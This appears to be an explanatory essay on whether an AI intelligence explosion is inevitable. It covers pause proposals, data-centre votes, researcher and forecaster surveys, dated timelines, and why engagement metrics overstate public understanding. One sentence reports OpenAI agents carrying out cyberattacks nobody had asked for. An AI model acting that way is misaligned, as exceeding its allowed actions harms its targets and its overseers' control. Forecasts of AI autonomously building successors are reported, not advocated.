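The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated how much time such measures would gain. The first three rows come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean.

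| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks; about 4 weeks | Full automation of AI research; automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months | The same two milestones |
| Limiting capabilities work to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

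The six-week delay sets progress back so little because only pretraining stopped. Researchers could keep improving their methods, so the next AI model will start later but should benefit from what they learn by then. Lifland thinks the estimated setback is slightly too low, but even 10 days would be far less than six weeks.

Waiting periods apply to every new model, so the delays add up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a case in which self-improvement takes off and continues for six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait per model would delay superintelligence by only 37 days. The delay is shorter than 84 days because researchers can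 keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

All these estimates come from one research group or its model, so they don't independently confirm one another. But the reason for the small effects is convincing, and the voluntary measures fall far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström compared that month's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but changed the 50 to 85 after seeing the 14-day offer.

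### Votes against data centres

Voters can also slow AI by limiting its computing power. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters favoured restricting data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. In all, voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial bans.

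Hardly any of this was about a singularity. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists concerns about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the local grid. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, which already has over 200 data centres. Several towns there banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts.

A company can respond to a local ban by building elsewhere, so these votes probably slow the growth of computing power only slightly. Similar bans by states or the federal government would have a larger effect. The votes also show that people can restrain AI without agreeing about superintelligence, or even thinking about it.

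### Does believing it is inevitable make it more likely?

In the middle row of the first table, a rival should race if it thinks the other is less than 44 per cent likely to stop. If both believe that nobody will ever stop, both race, and their belief comes true even though stopping together was possible and better for both.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise fits this pattern, if Kaplan's explanation is accurate. In an older example, many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944, the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason. The war with Japan gave others a reason to stay, so fear of a German bomb explains the start of the project better than its continuation.

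Expectations can also speed up a technology. From the 1990s, the chip industry published shared roadmaps based on Moore's law, so each company invested to meet the dates it expected its suppliers and rivals to meet. This planning helped produce the regular doublings in transistor counts.

Expecting rapid progress can prompt people to prepare. Amodei wrote in September that two things had convinced him to call for a slowdown: faster AI progress and an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, refers to "the coming intelligence explosion" in a comment on the employees' statement, yet he wants people to build the tools to control its pace before they need them.

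These examples can't show which effect is larger, but they suggest that it matters what people consider inevitable. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "inevitable" but describes the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. Someone who thinks powerful AI is certain to come can still work to make it safer, but has less reason to support an agreement to stop, and the agreement may fail without that support.

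Vinge's claim that a singularity will happen whatever people do is therefore not justified. No agreement has yet stopped frontier AI development, so events have not refuted him, but his argument depends on how people judge the risk and whether they can check on one another, and both can change. Good's claim that an explosion must follow from the nature of intelligence also lacks support. Whether one would follow once AI can do AI research is unknown, and political decisions can't settle it. "Inevitable" is defensible only as a conditional forecast that a singularity may happen on the world's current path unless people or technical obstacles prevent it.

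## What do forecasters and AI researchers expect?

Most AI researchers consider an intelligence explosion possible, but very few treat it as certain. Many surveys cover only when respondents expect AI to match people, not what they expect to happen next. A few have included questions about an intelligence explosion.

### Surveys about the explosion

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. About 300 of them rated how likely it was that an argument much like Good's was broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this loop could make progress "more than an order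 of magnitude faster". The table compares their answers, which AI Impacts published, with those from a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Researchers in 2016 | Researchers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

Opinion hardly changed in seven years, even though ChatGPT was released during that time. The word "could" also makes the argument easier to accept, since someone can agree that the loop could have this effect but think it probably won't. Other respondents answered a more direct question about what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of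 that point, and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years.

These answers roughly show what researchers think, but they are a poor guide to dates. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do all *tasks* by 2047, but when asked about all *occupations*, they gave the same chance by 2116, even though the two questions describe nearly the same event. Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and few of those had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive.

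Earlier surveys had a worse problem in how they chose respondents. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticizes Bostrom for relying on polls in which about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. Belief in a singularity was common in those circles, so the polls may partly have measured how many believers attended. The 2023 survey is less open to this objection because it invited everyone who had published at any of six large venues.

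For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but in 16 of the interviews researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power. Staff at leading AI companies tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

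Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Academics said companies have to impress investors, and one said colleagues might call anyone who raised the subject "a bit of a crackpot". The interviews can't show how common each view is, because the interviewers looked for people who had worked on the subject and asked them to recommend others.

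More recently, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote that AI's effect on research had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but was probably getting close (Chan, Winter et al., 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). They calculated that if AI did all the research and the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They did not say how likely this is. The signatures show that prominent scientists take the idea seriously, but not how common that view is, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

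### A tripled pace by 2029

In a small pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) asked forecasters to estimate the chance that AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and 8 per cent among ten "superforecasters", who had proved unusually accurate on other subjects.

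The study measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in all. For the pace to triple, effective compute would have to grow another millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled does not meet this standard. Scores on the index METR used rise roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so doubling the pace is like going from tenfold growth in computing power a year to a hundredfold. The pilot also covered the whole frontier over two years, while METR assessed one company over about one year and compared it with 2024 and 2025, when progress may already have been faster than in the pilot's baseline. It will be two more years before anyone can say whether the event occurred,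 but a doubling by late 2026 makes a tripling by 2029 look more likely than it did when the forecasters answered.

Some specialists were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend.

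The pilot also asked what would change the forecasters' minds. On the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, at 20.5 per cent. That removed most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration, but not about its effects. The experts' median was above 18 per cent for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. With only 18 participants, a few different answers could have changed these medians a lot.

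### The largest current panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. AGI here means a system on sale that can do at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every desk job better than a strong professional, at no more than five times the cost. A company could automate its own AI research long before meeting this demanding standard.

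The panel has tended to underestimate near-term progress. In the same round, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 33 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 did so soon after that survey closed, though this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

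The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would at least help to solve one by 2040. The Riemann proof came in November 2026. These errors are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late an estimate for AGI. They are weaker evidence about whether AI progress would then accelerate itself, because a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right about diminishing returns.

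An early LEAP question asked what share of the panel would later choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI progress by 2030. People misquoted the result, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of slower progress, but expected the panel to be divided, could have answered 23 per cent. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe the mistake, and the institute corrected its wording.

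### Forecasts with dates

Individual forecasts differ in what they predict as well as when.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, November 2026 | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Clark, 2026 | AI that could build its own successor with no human involvement | More than 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as of February 2026 | Superintelligence | About mid-2031 |
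| METR's simple model, February 2026 | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development | Median of late 2032 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Todd's date, which Mowshowitz quotes, comes from extending Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude does. Such trends can flatten when only the hardest work is left. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark argues that AI already does most of the engineering and that AI progress seldom needs radical new ideas. He counted it as weak evidence against his view that AI had shown no insight comparable to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. The Riemann proof has since weakened that objection. But Clark is predicting that AI will do research autonomously, which would not necessarily speed up progress.

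METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes deliberately cautious assumptions. It leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, which both drive the AI Futures Project's more complicated model. Even so, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of its simulations. All such models depend heavily on guesses. In the AI Futures model, changing one assumption about how quickly longer tasks become manageable for AI can move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

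Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected 2026 to bring systems capable of new insights, and it did. That doesn't support his claim that a takeoff was under way, because steady progress could have produced the same result.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in sixty years of trying, and that AI has improved smoothly and predictably as computing power and data have grown. That is a fair answer to claims that an explosion has already happened, but it is weak evidence about the future, since nobody has yet built the ultraintelligent machine that Good's argument starts with. Other sceptics expect such a machine, but not soon. Ege Erdil, who helped write Epoch's survey of research returns, has argued that AGI is decades away.

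### How earlier forecasts have done

Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century was wrong. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. A 25-year window is easier to hit than a single date, but the forecast was bold in 1993 and now looks much better than most AI researchers would have expected then.

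Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would match human intelligence and pass the Turing test, in which it has to convince judges that it is human. That forecast is still unresolved. AI can already pass short versions of the test and outdo people at much intellectual work, but it remains worse at some other tasks. It is too early to check his 2045 date for the singularity, but the price of computing, from which he derived it, has fallen more slowly than he expected.

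*AI 2027* is the most detailed of these forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarized it as gradual improvement in AI agents in 2025 and 2026, an intelligence explosion that passes the human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence by early 2028. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's measured speed-up several months ahead of the scenario, which is good evidence for its account of the early stages. Most people doubted the explosion itself, and its predicted date has not arrived. Even Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, has given a later median of around 2031 for AGI.

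Forecasters' past accuracy does not yet show whose timeline to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025 slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Both groups expected similar progress in the short run, so one year's results could not show which group was right about the longer run.

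### Why the same evidence does not settle it

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on this disagreement in July 2025, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Its report, by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describes four ways in which automation might go:

- **Explosion.** AI does more and more of the work, and the gain in productivity grows from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold and then a thousandfold. Bottlenecks appear but soon give way.
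- **Fizzle.** AI takes over the research, but the extra work yields too little progress to keep the process going.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some tasks resist automation and limit the pace of the whole.
- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over a task, people discover that further progress needs something else that only they can do. Research may become very fast, but people stay at the centre of it.

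A doubling of the pace of research is consistent with all four. If AI makes half the work instantaneous and never learns to do the other half, research becomes twice as fast and stays at that speed. In an explosion, research also becomes twice as fast before it becomes ten times as fast.

Each side can also explain away results that seem to contradict its view. When the workshop met, AI models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer. When AI automates another task, one side takes it as a sign of momentum and the other as a sign that the easy tasks are running out. Toner and colleagues concluded that an explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

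They still thought some evidence would help. They ranked research work in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They suggested timing how long AI takes to reach each one. By late 2026, models were outdoing experts at designing some experiments, which belongs to the third level. But clear evidence about the top level might come only shortly before full automation. It would also help to know whether researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do, as the expanding pie argument predicts.

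### Probability and inevitability

A probability below 100 per cent for a particular date does not rule out inevitability in the long run. Someone could give a tripled pace by 2029 a 20 per cent chance and still think it was bound to happen eventually. Uncertainty also does not show that the outcome is open. The answer in a sealed envelope is already fixed, even if someone who hasn't opened it can only be 60 per cent sure what it is.

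A forecaster who gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening by a certain date can't also call it inevitable by that date. The probability falls further when the outcome depends on several conditions. Clark gives a chance of about 60 per cent that AI will be able to build its successor by the end of 2028, and Forethought gives about 50 per cent that AI improving its own software would then sustain acceleration. Together, these forecasts imply a chance of about 30 per cent that both conditions will hold. Neither source makes that calculation, and other routes to a singularity would raise the total probability.

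Few AI researchers have said they are close to certain that the intelligence explosion argument is right. In the 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of respondents chose the highest available answer, a probability of 81 to 100 per cent, and some of them may have meant less than 100 per cent.

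## Do views, shares and sales show that the public understands the idea?

Surveys of researchers leave out the general public, most of whom come across the idea of a singularity, if at all, in a viral essay, a video or a news story. Writers often judge how far the idea has spread by engagement metrics, such as views, shares and purchases. These show that the subject attracts a great deal of attention, but they are poor evidence that people understand it. The few direct tests of what people know suggest that worry about AI is much more common than knowledge of how it works.

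Someone who understands the idea can explain how AI might help make better AI, and what would have to be true for progress to keep accelerating. Knowing only that AI is improving quickly is not enough. They don't have to believe that progress will keep accelerating.

### An essay with 80 million views

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company, posted a 5,000-word essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He compared the moment to February 2020, just before most people noticed COVID, and wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job without him. Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Something big is happening on Ai, like Covid'. The post goes viral* (2026) gives the essay more than 60 million views. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) reports 73 million after two days, according to X's "not-always-reliable metrics". Nahman's *The "world"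 according to AI pushers* later reported 80 million on X alone.

Some writers reported these views as reads, downloads or users. Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the essay "has been read over 70 million times". Lanos wrote in *Something Big Is Happening* that it had been "downloaded more than 80 million times". SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated 72 million views with "more than a third of the platform's users", which could be right only if every view came from a different person and X had fewer than about 216 million users.

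In the same article, SmarterX describes an enormous gap between what insiders know and what the public understands, and hopes only that the essay will start a conversation. Its summary of the essay also shows how an argument can get lost even when somebody has read it closely. The summary covers jobs, savings and the benefits of learning to use AI, but leaves out Shumer's argument that AI was already helping to build the next AI, which is the part most relevant to a singularity.

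### A report, a scenario and a book

Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI building itself was a "now-viral blog post" by the next day, according to Nolan in *Fortune*. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" then "erupted on social media". Neither article gives a view count.

The two articles could leave readers with different ideas of what Anthropic wanted. The *Fortune* headline says the company urged a global pause, and the conditions appear only in the text below. *RSI Is the New AGI* says Anthropic revived the idea of a pause without advocating a halt to all research. Neither article mentions that Anthropic called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", so someone could have followed the news coverage without learning the company's position on inevitability.

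*AI 2027*, the scenario of an intelligence explosion, also found a large audience. In a round-up of reactions from the first few weeks, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited the web page and 166,000 had watched one of the interviews. A video about the scenario had 8.9 million views by December 2025, according to 80,000 Hours (2025), the careers nonprofit that made it. Three months later, Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that it had passed 10 million. Most of the audience for *AI 2027* may therefore have seen a retelling and never opened the original.

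In the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI (2025), where both work, wrote in a fundraising appeal that December that millions had viewed their interviews and that the book's core ideas were "increasingly a part of the public discourse". It added that strangers and friends now seemed much more aware of the issue.

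This is a claim about awareness, and even for that the evidence is weak, because people who talk to MIRI's staff are not a random sample and many of them probably know what MIRI does. MIRI was careful about the larger claim, saying that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It said its goal was for people to understand the situation rather than for the media to cover it, and it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments were working.

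### What the counters count

According to X's *About view counts*, anyone who is logged in and views a post counts as a viewer, whether they see it in their feed, in a search or on a profile. Authors' views of their own posts count too. X's developer guide defines the equivalent measure as the number of times a post appeared on a screen, so one person who sees it twice counts twice. Shumer's essay takes about 20 minutes to read, but a person scrolling past it could add a view in a second.

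YouTube has loosened its definition of a view. Since 24 August 2026, it has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video starts playing by itself on the home page (YouTube, 2026). It now calls the old measure an "engaged view", which requires someone to click on the video or watch past the first few seconds. For Shorts, its short vertical videos, YouTube had already dropped the minimum watching time in March 2025, and it counts replays too. PPC Land, a trade publication, points out that YouTube never published how many seconds a long video used to need. The commonly quoted figure of 30 seconds comes from YouTube's rules for advertisements.

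A video's views from before and after these changes are therefore not comparable. Most of the figures for the *AI 2027* video date from the stricter period, and 80,000 Hours also published watch time, which is more useful. The 8.9 million views totalled 1.4 million hours, or about nine and a half minutes each, and the average view covered 29 per cent of the video. Unless people replayed parts of it, at most 29 per cent of the views, or about 2.6 million, were complete. The number could be that high only if all the other views ended immediately, so it is probably much lower.

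The team credits the video's success to its cinematic production, story and presenter, and calls repeated testing of titles and thumbnail images "crucial". This is another reason not to treat views as a measure of learning, since a better thumbnail can attract more viewers to the same explanation. The critic Matt Reardon complained that the video did not really make an argument. If he is right, even people who watched it to the end may not have learned one.

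Book rankings have a different problem, because they depend on what else is selling. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number 7 on the *New York Times* combined nonfiction list and number 8 in hardcover, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Yet it does not appear among the ten hardcover nonfiction bestsellers that Publishers Weekly (2025) listed for its launch week. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the *Times* ranks cooking, diet and self-help books separately, and such books made up half of the Publishers Weekly list. Neither list gives the number of copies sold, and a commenter on the LessWrong post wondered what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews.

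| Metric | What adds to it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| View on X | The post appears on a logged-in user's screen | Whether the person read it, or had already seen it |
| View on YouTube since August 2026 | The first frame plays | Whether the person chose to watch |
| Engaged view on YouTube | A click, or watching past the first seconds | Whether the person watched the rest |
| Share | Someone passes on the post or link | Whether that person opened it |
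| Bestseller rank | Selling more than other books that week | How many copies sold, and how many buyers read them |

### From display to understanding

Several things have to happen between a post appearing on a screen and somebody understanding it, and some people drop out each time. The following numbers are invented. Suppose X displays an essay 10 million times, each time to a different person. If 5 per cent open it, half of those read to the end and 40 per cent of those readers understand the argument, then

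10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 100,000.

The essay has taught the argument to 100,000 of the 10 million people who saw it, or 1 per cent. That is still a large audience by the standards of most writing about AI.

The result depends heavily on percentages that the public can't see. If only 2 per cent open the essay, 30 per cent of them finish it and 20 per cent of those understand it, the total falls to 12,000. If the three figures are 10, 60 and 60 per cent, it rises to 360,000. So two essays with the same view count could differ thirtyfold in how many people understood them.

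People can agree with an idea without understanding it. One person may accept a headline about runaway AI because it fits what they already feared, while another may study the argument and reject it. Likes and approving comments can come from either group, or from people who only enjoyed the writing. About 4 per cent of the views of the *AI 2027* video led to a like, but this does not show what the other viewers thought.

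### Sharing without reading

People often share articles without reading them. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. About 75 per cent of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. Politically extreme content, and content that matched the user's own politics, received more of these shares.

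Some of those people may have read the article elsewhere before they saw it on Facebook, so 75 per cent is not the exact proportion who shared without reading. The links were also mostly to news and politics, whereas Shumer's essay was on X itself, so people could read it without leaving the site. The finding is still strong evidence that shares can't be used to count readers.

An earlier study of Twitter (now X) is better known but easier to misread. In *Social Clicks* (2016), Maksym Gabielkov and colleagues followed links to five major news organizations for a month. They matched 2.8 million shares with 9.6 million clicks and found that about 59 per cent of the links received no clicks. *The Washington Post* reported this under the headline "6 in 10 of you will share this link without reading it". But the study counted each link once, however many people shared or opened it, so the figure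 doesn't measure how many people share links without reading them.

From the same data, Gabielkov and colleagues estimated that the shares could have produced 75 billion views if every follower had seen every post, or roughly 7,800 potential views for each click. Most followers never see most posts, so people who do see a post click more often than this ratio suggests. Multiplying shares by followers therefore produces an enormous audience figure that is little evidence of how many people saw the posts or read what was shared.

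Sharing articles without reading them is partly habit, and a simple prompt can change it. In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to share an unopened article whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the question. People who open an article may still not read or understand it, but the result suggests that many who share without reading are not deliberately avoiding the article.

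### Feeling informed

People who share something may also come to feel that they know more about it. In *I share, therefore I know?*, Adrian Ward and colleagues (2022) gave 98 students online articles that they could read, share, both or neither. Reading an article increased how much the students knew and how much they thought they knew. Sharing one increased how much they thought they knew, even when they had not read it.

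In later experiments, the effect was stronger when people shared under their own names, shared with friends or chose freely what to share. This fits the explanation that sharing led them to see themselves as knowledgeable about the subject. In the last experiment, active Facebook users read a beginner's guide to investing, and some were then asked to share it. Those who shared it took more risk with an imaginary $10,000 retirement fund than those who had only read it.

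These experiments did not involve AI, and the first was small. But if the effect also applies to writing about AI, a viral essay could leave many people feeling better informed without having learned much. Asking them whether they understood it would then lead researchers to overestimate public understanding even more.

Previews can have a similar effect. In *A little bit of knowledge* (2019), Nicolas Anspach and colleagues randomly assigned about a thousand people to read a full article on genetically modified food, a Facebook preview of it, or nothing. People who saw only the preview learned slightly more than those who saw nothing, but they tended to overestimate how much they knew, especially if they were inclined to rely on strong feelings.

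A more general reason for caution is that people can overestimate how well they understand something. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step explanation of how some of them worked. Most people gave themselves lower ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for the plots of films, probably because people can easily tell when they don't remember a name or a story.

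The intelligence explosion is an explanation, and people are likely to overestimate how well they understand explanations. "AI builds better AI, which builds better AI" is easy to repeat and seems complete. Gaps in understanding appear when someone has to say what happens if each discovery takes three times as much work as the last, or if the laboratory has no spare chips for experiments. This problem may be especially common with *AI 2027*, since viewers can follow its plot without knowing why it predicts that research will speed up.

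A newer concern is that many people now get the main points of a long essay from a chatbot. In experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) found that people who learned about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from an AI summary later wrote shorter and more generic advice than people who had searched the web. This was true even when both groups had access to the same facts. The summaries were not necessarily wrong, but people seemed to learn less deeply when they did not have to find and combine the information themselves.

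### What the public knows about AI

Surveys that test understanding can measure it more directly than engagement metrics, but many surveys measure awareness, concern or opinion instead. The 2025 American surveys below show how much the answers can differ.

| What the survey measured | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 95% had heard at least a little about AI | Pew Research Center, June |
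| Concern | 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% more excited than concerned | Pew Research Center, June |
| Opinion on policy | 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be developed | Future of Life Institute, September and October |
| Tested knowledge | 28% chose the best description of how a chatbot answers a question | Searchlight Institute, August |

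The last question offered four descriptions of how a chatbot like ChatGPT produces an answer. The most accurate was that it predicts which words come next, based on patterns it has learned. But 45 per cent thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, 21 per cent that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent that a person writes the answer.

Random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so 28 per cent is hardly better than chance. That doesn't mean nearly everyone was guessing, since guessers would have chosen the human writer far more often than 6 per cent of the time. The question is also a little unfair to people who had watched a chatbot search the web and concluded that it looks things up. Even so, someone who thinks a chatbot retrieves stored answers will probably struggle to see how one could discover a better algorithm, so an intelligence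 explosion will seem impossible to them because of a mistake about how chatbots work.

None of these surveys tested whether people understand recursive self-improvement, which is different from knowing how a chatbot works. Someone who chose the right description of a chatbot may never have heard of diminishing returns. People can also follow Good's argument without knowing how language models produce text, as readers did in 1965.

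Asking people whether they understand AI is a poor substitute for testing them. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 67 per cent agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is. The gap between this figure and the 28 per cent in the other survey is meaningless, because the two surveys covered different populations and asked about different things. But Rozenblit and Keil's work would lead us to expect many people to be confident.

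People can also confuse using AI with understanding it. SmarterX reported in February 2026 that about half of American workers said they never used AI and 12 per cent said they used it every day. Daily users probably know better than others what current models can do, which helps them judge Shumer's claims about his job but not whether AI research will accelerate.

People can also be concerned about AI without considering it a priority. The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polls, even in a scenario with dangerous autonomous hacking. It reasoned that this measure is hard to move. Climate change, which worries many people, had scored 1 per cent the month before. Far more people will therefore say in surveys that they are concerned about AI than will name it as their greatest concern.

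### Opinions about a law that never existed

People often answer survey questions about things they have never heard of. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion, although there was no such act. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. *The Washington Post* repeated the experiment nationally in 1995, and 43 per cent took a side, with 24 per cent favouring repeal and 19 per cent opposing it.

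Many of these people probably guessed what the act was about from its name and answered according to how much they trusted the government, so they were not necessarily lying or choosing at random. Such answers can show how much people trust the government, but not what they think of the act.

In *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010), Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith found that people in Britain who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions about invented issues. People who knew more about politics were less likely to, even though interest and knowledge usually go together. A viral essay that interests people in AI might therefore make them readier to answer questions about superintelligence without making them better able to.

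The 64 per cent who wanted to delay or forbid superhuman AI were answering a better question, because the survey described the technology and companies are actually trying to build it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions, so its wording deserves some scrutiny. But people can reasonably want proof of safety first without having a theory of self-improvement, just as they can want new medicines tested without knowing any pharmacology. The result is fair evidence of public caution, but almost none of how many people understand why AI might improve itself.

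The same is true of signatures. In October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. By the end of the year, more than 100,000 people had signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

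A signature shows that someone was willing to support the ban in public, but not why. One signer may expect an intelligence explosion, while another may worry about jobs, distrust technology companies or object on religious grounds. Hinton and Bengio clearly understand the technical argument, but we know that from their work, not their signatures. The total can't be used to estimate public opinion either, because people chose whether to sign, the campaign sought out supporters, and nobody collected the names of those who read the statement and disagreed.

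### A fair use of the numbers

Engagement metrics are good at measuring attention, and people have to encounter an argument before they can understand it. If a platform keeps its definition of a view constant, a rise from ten thousand views to ten million is strong evidence that a subject has reached more people. Watch time measures attention better than views do. People watched the *AI 2027* video for 1.4 million hours, at a cost that 80,000 Hours put at 11 cents an hour, and at least some of them probably learned something.

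Comments can show a little about what viewers took in. Some commenters objected that the *AI 2027* video was too speculative, or that language models are "prediction tools" that can't reach superintelligence. They had at least noticed a claim and found a reason to doubt it. But the video had only about one comment for every 250 views, and people who comment are not typical viewers.

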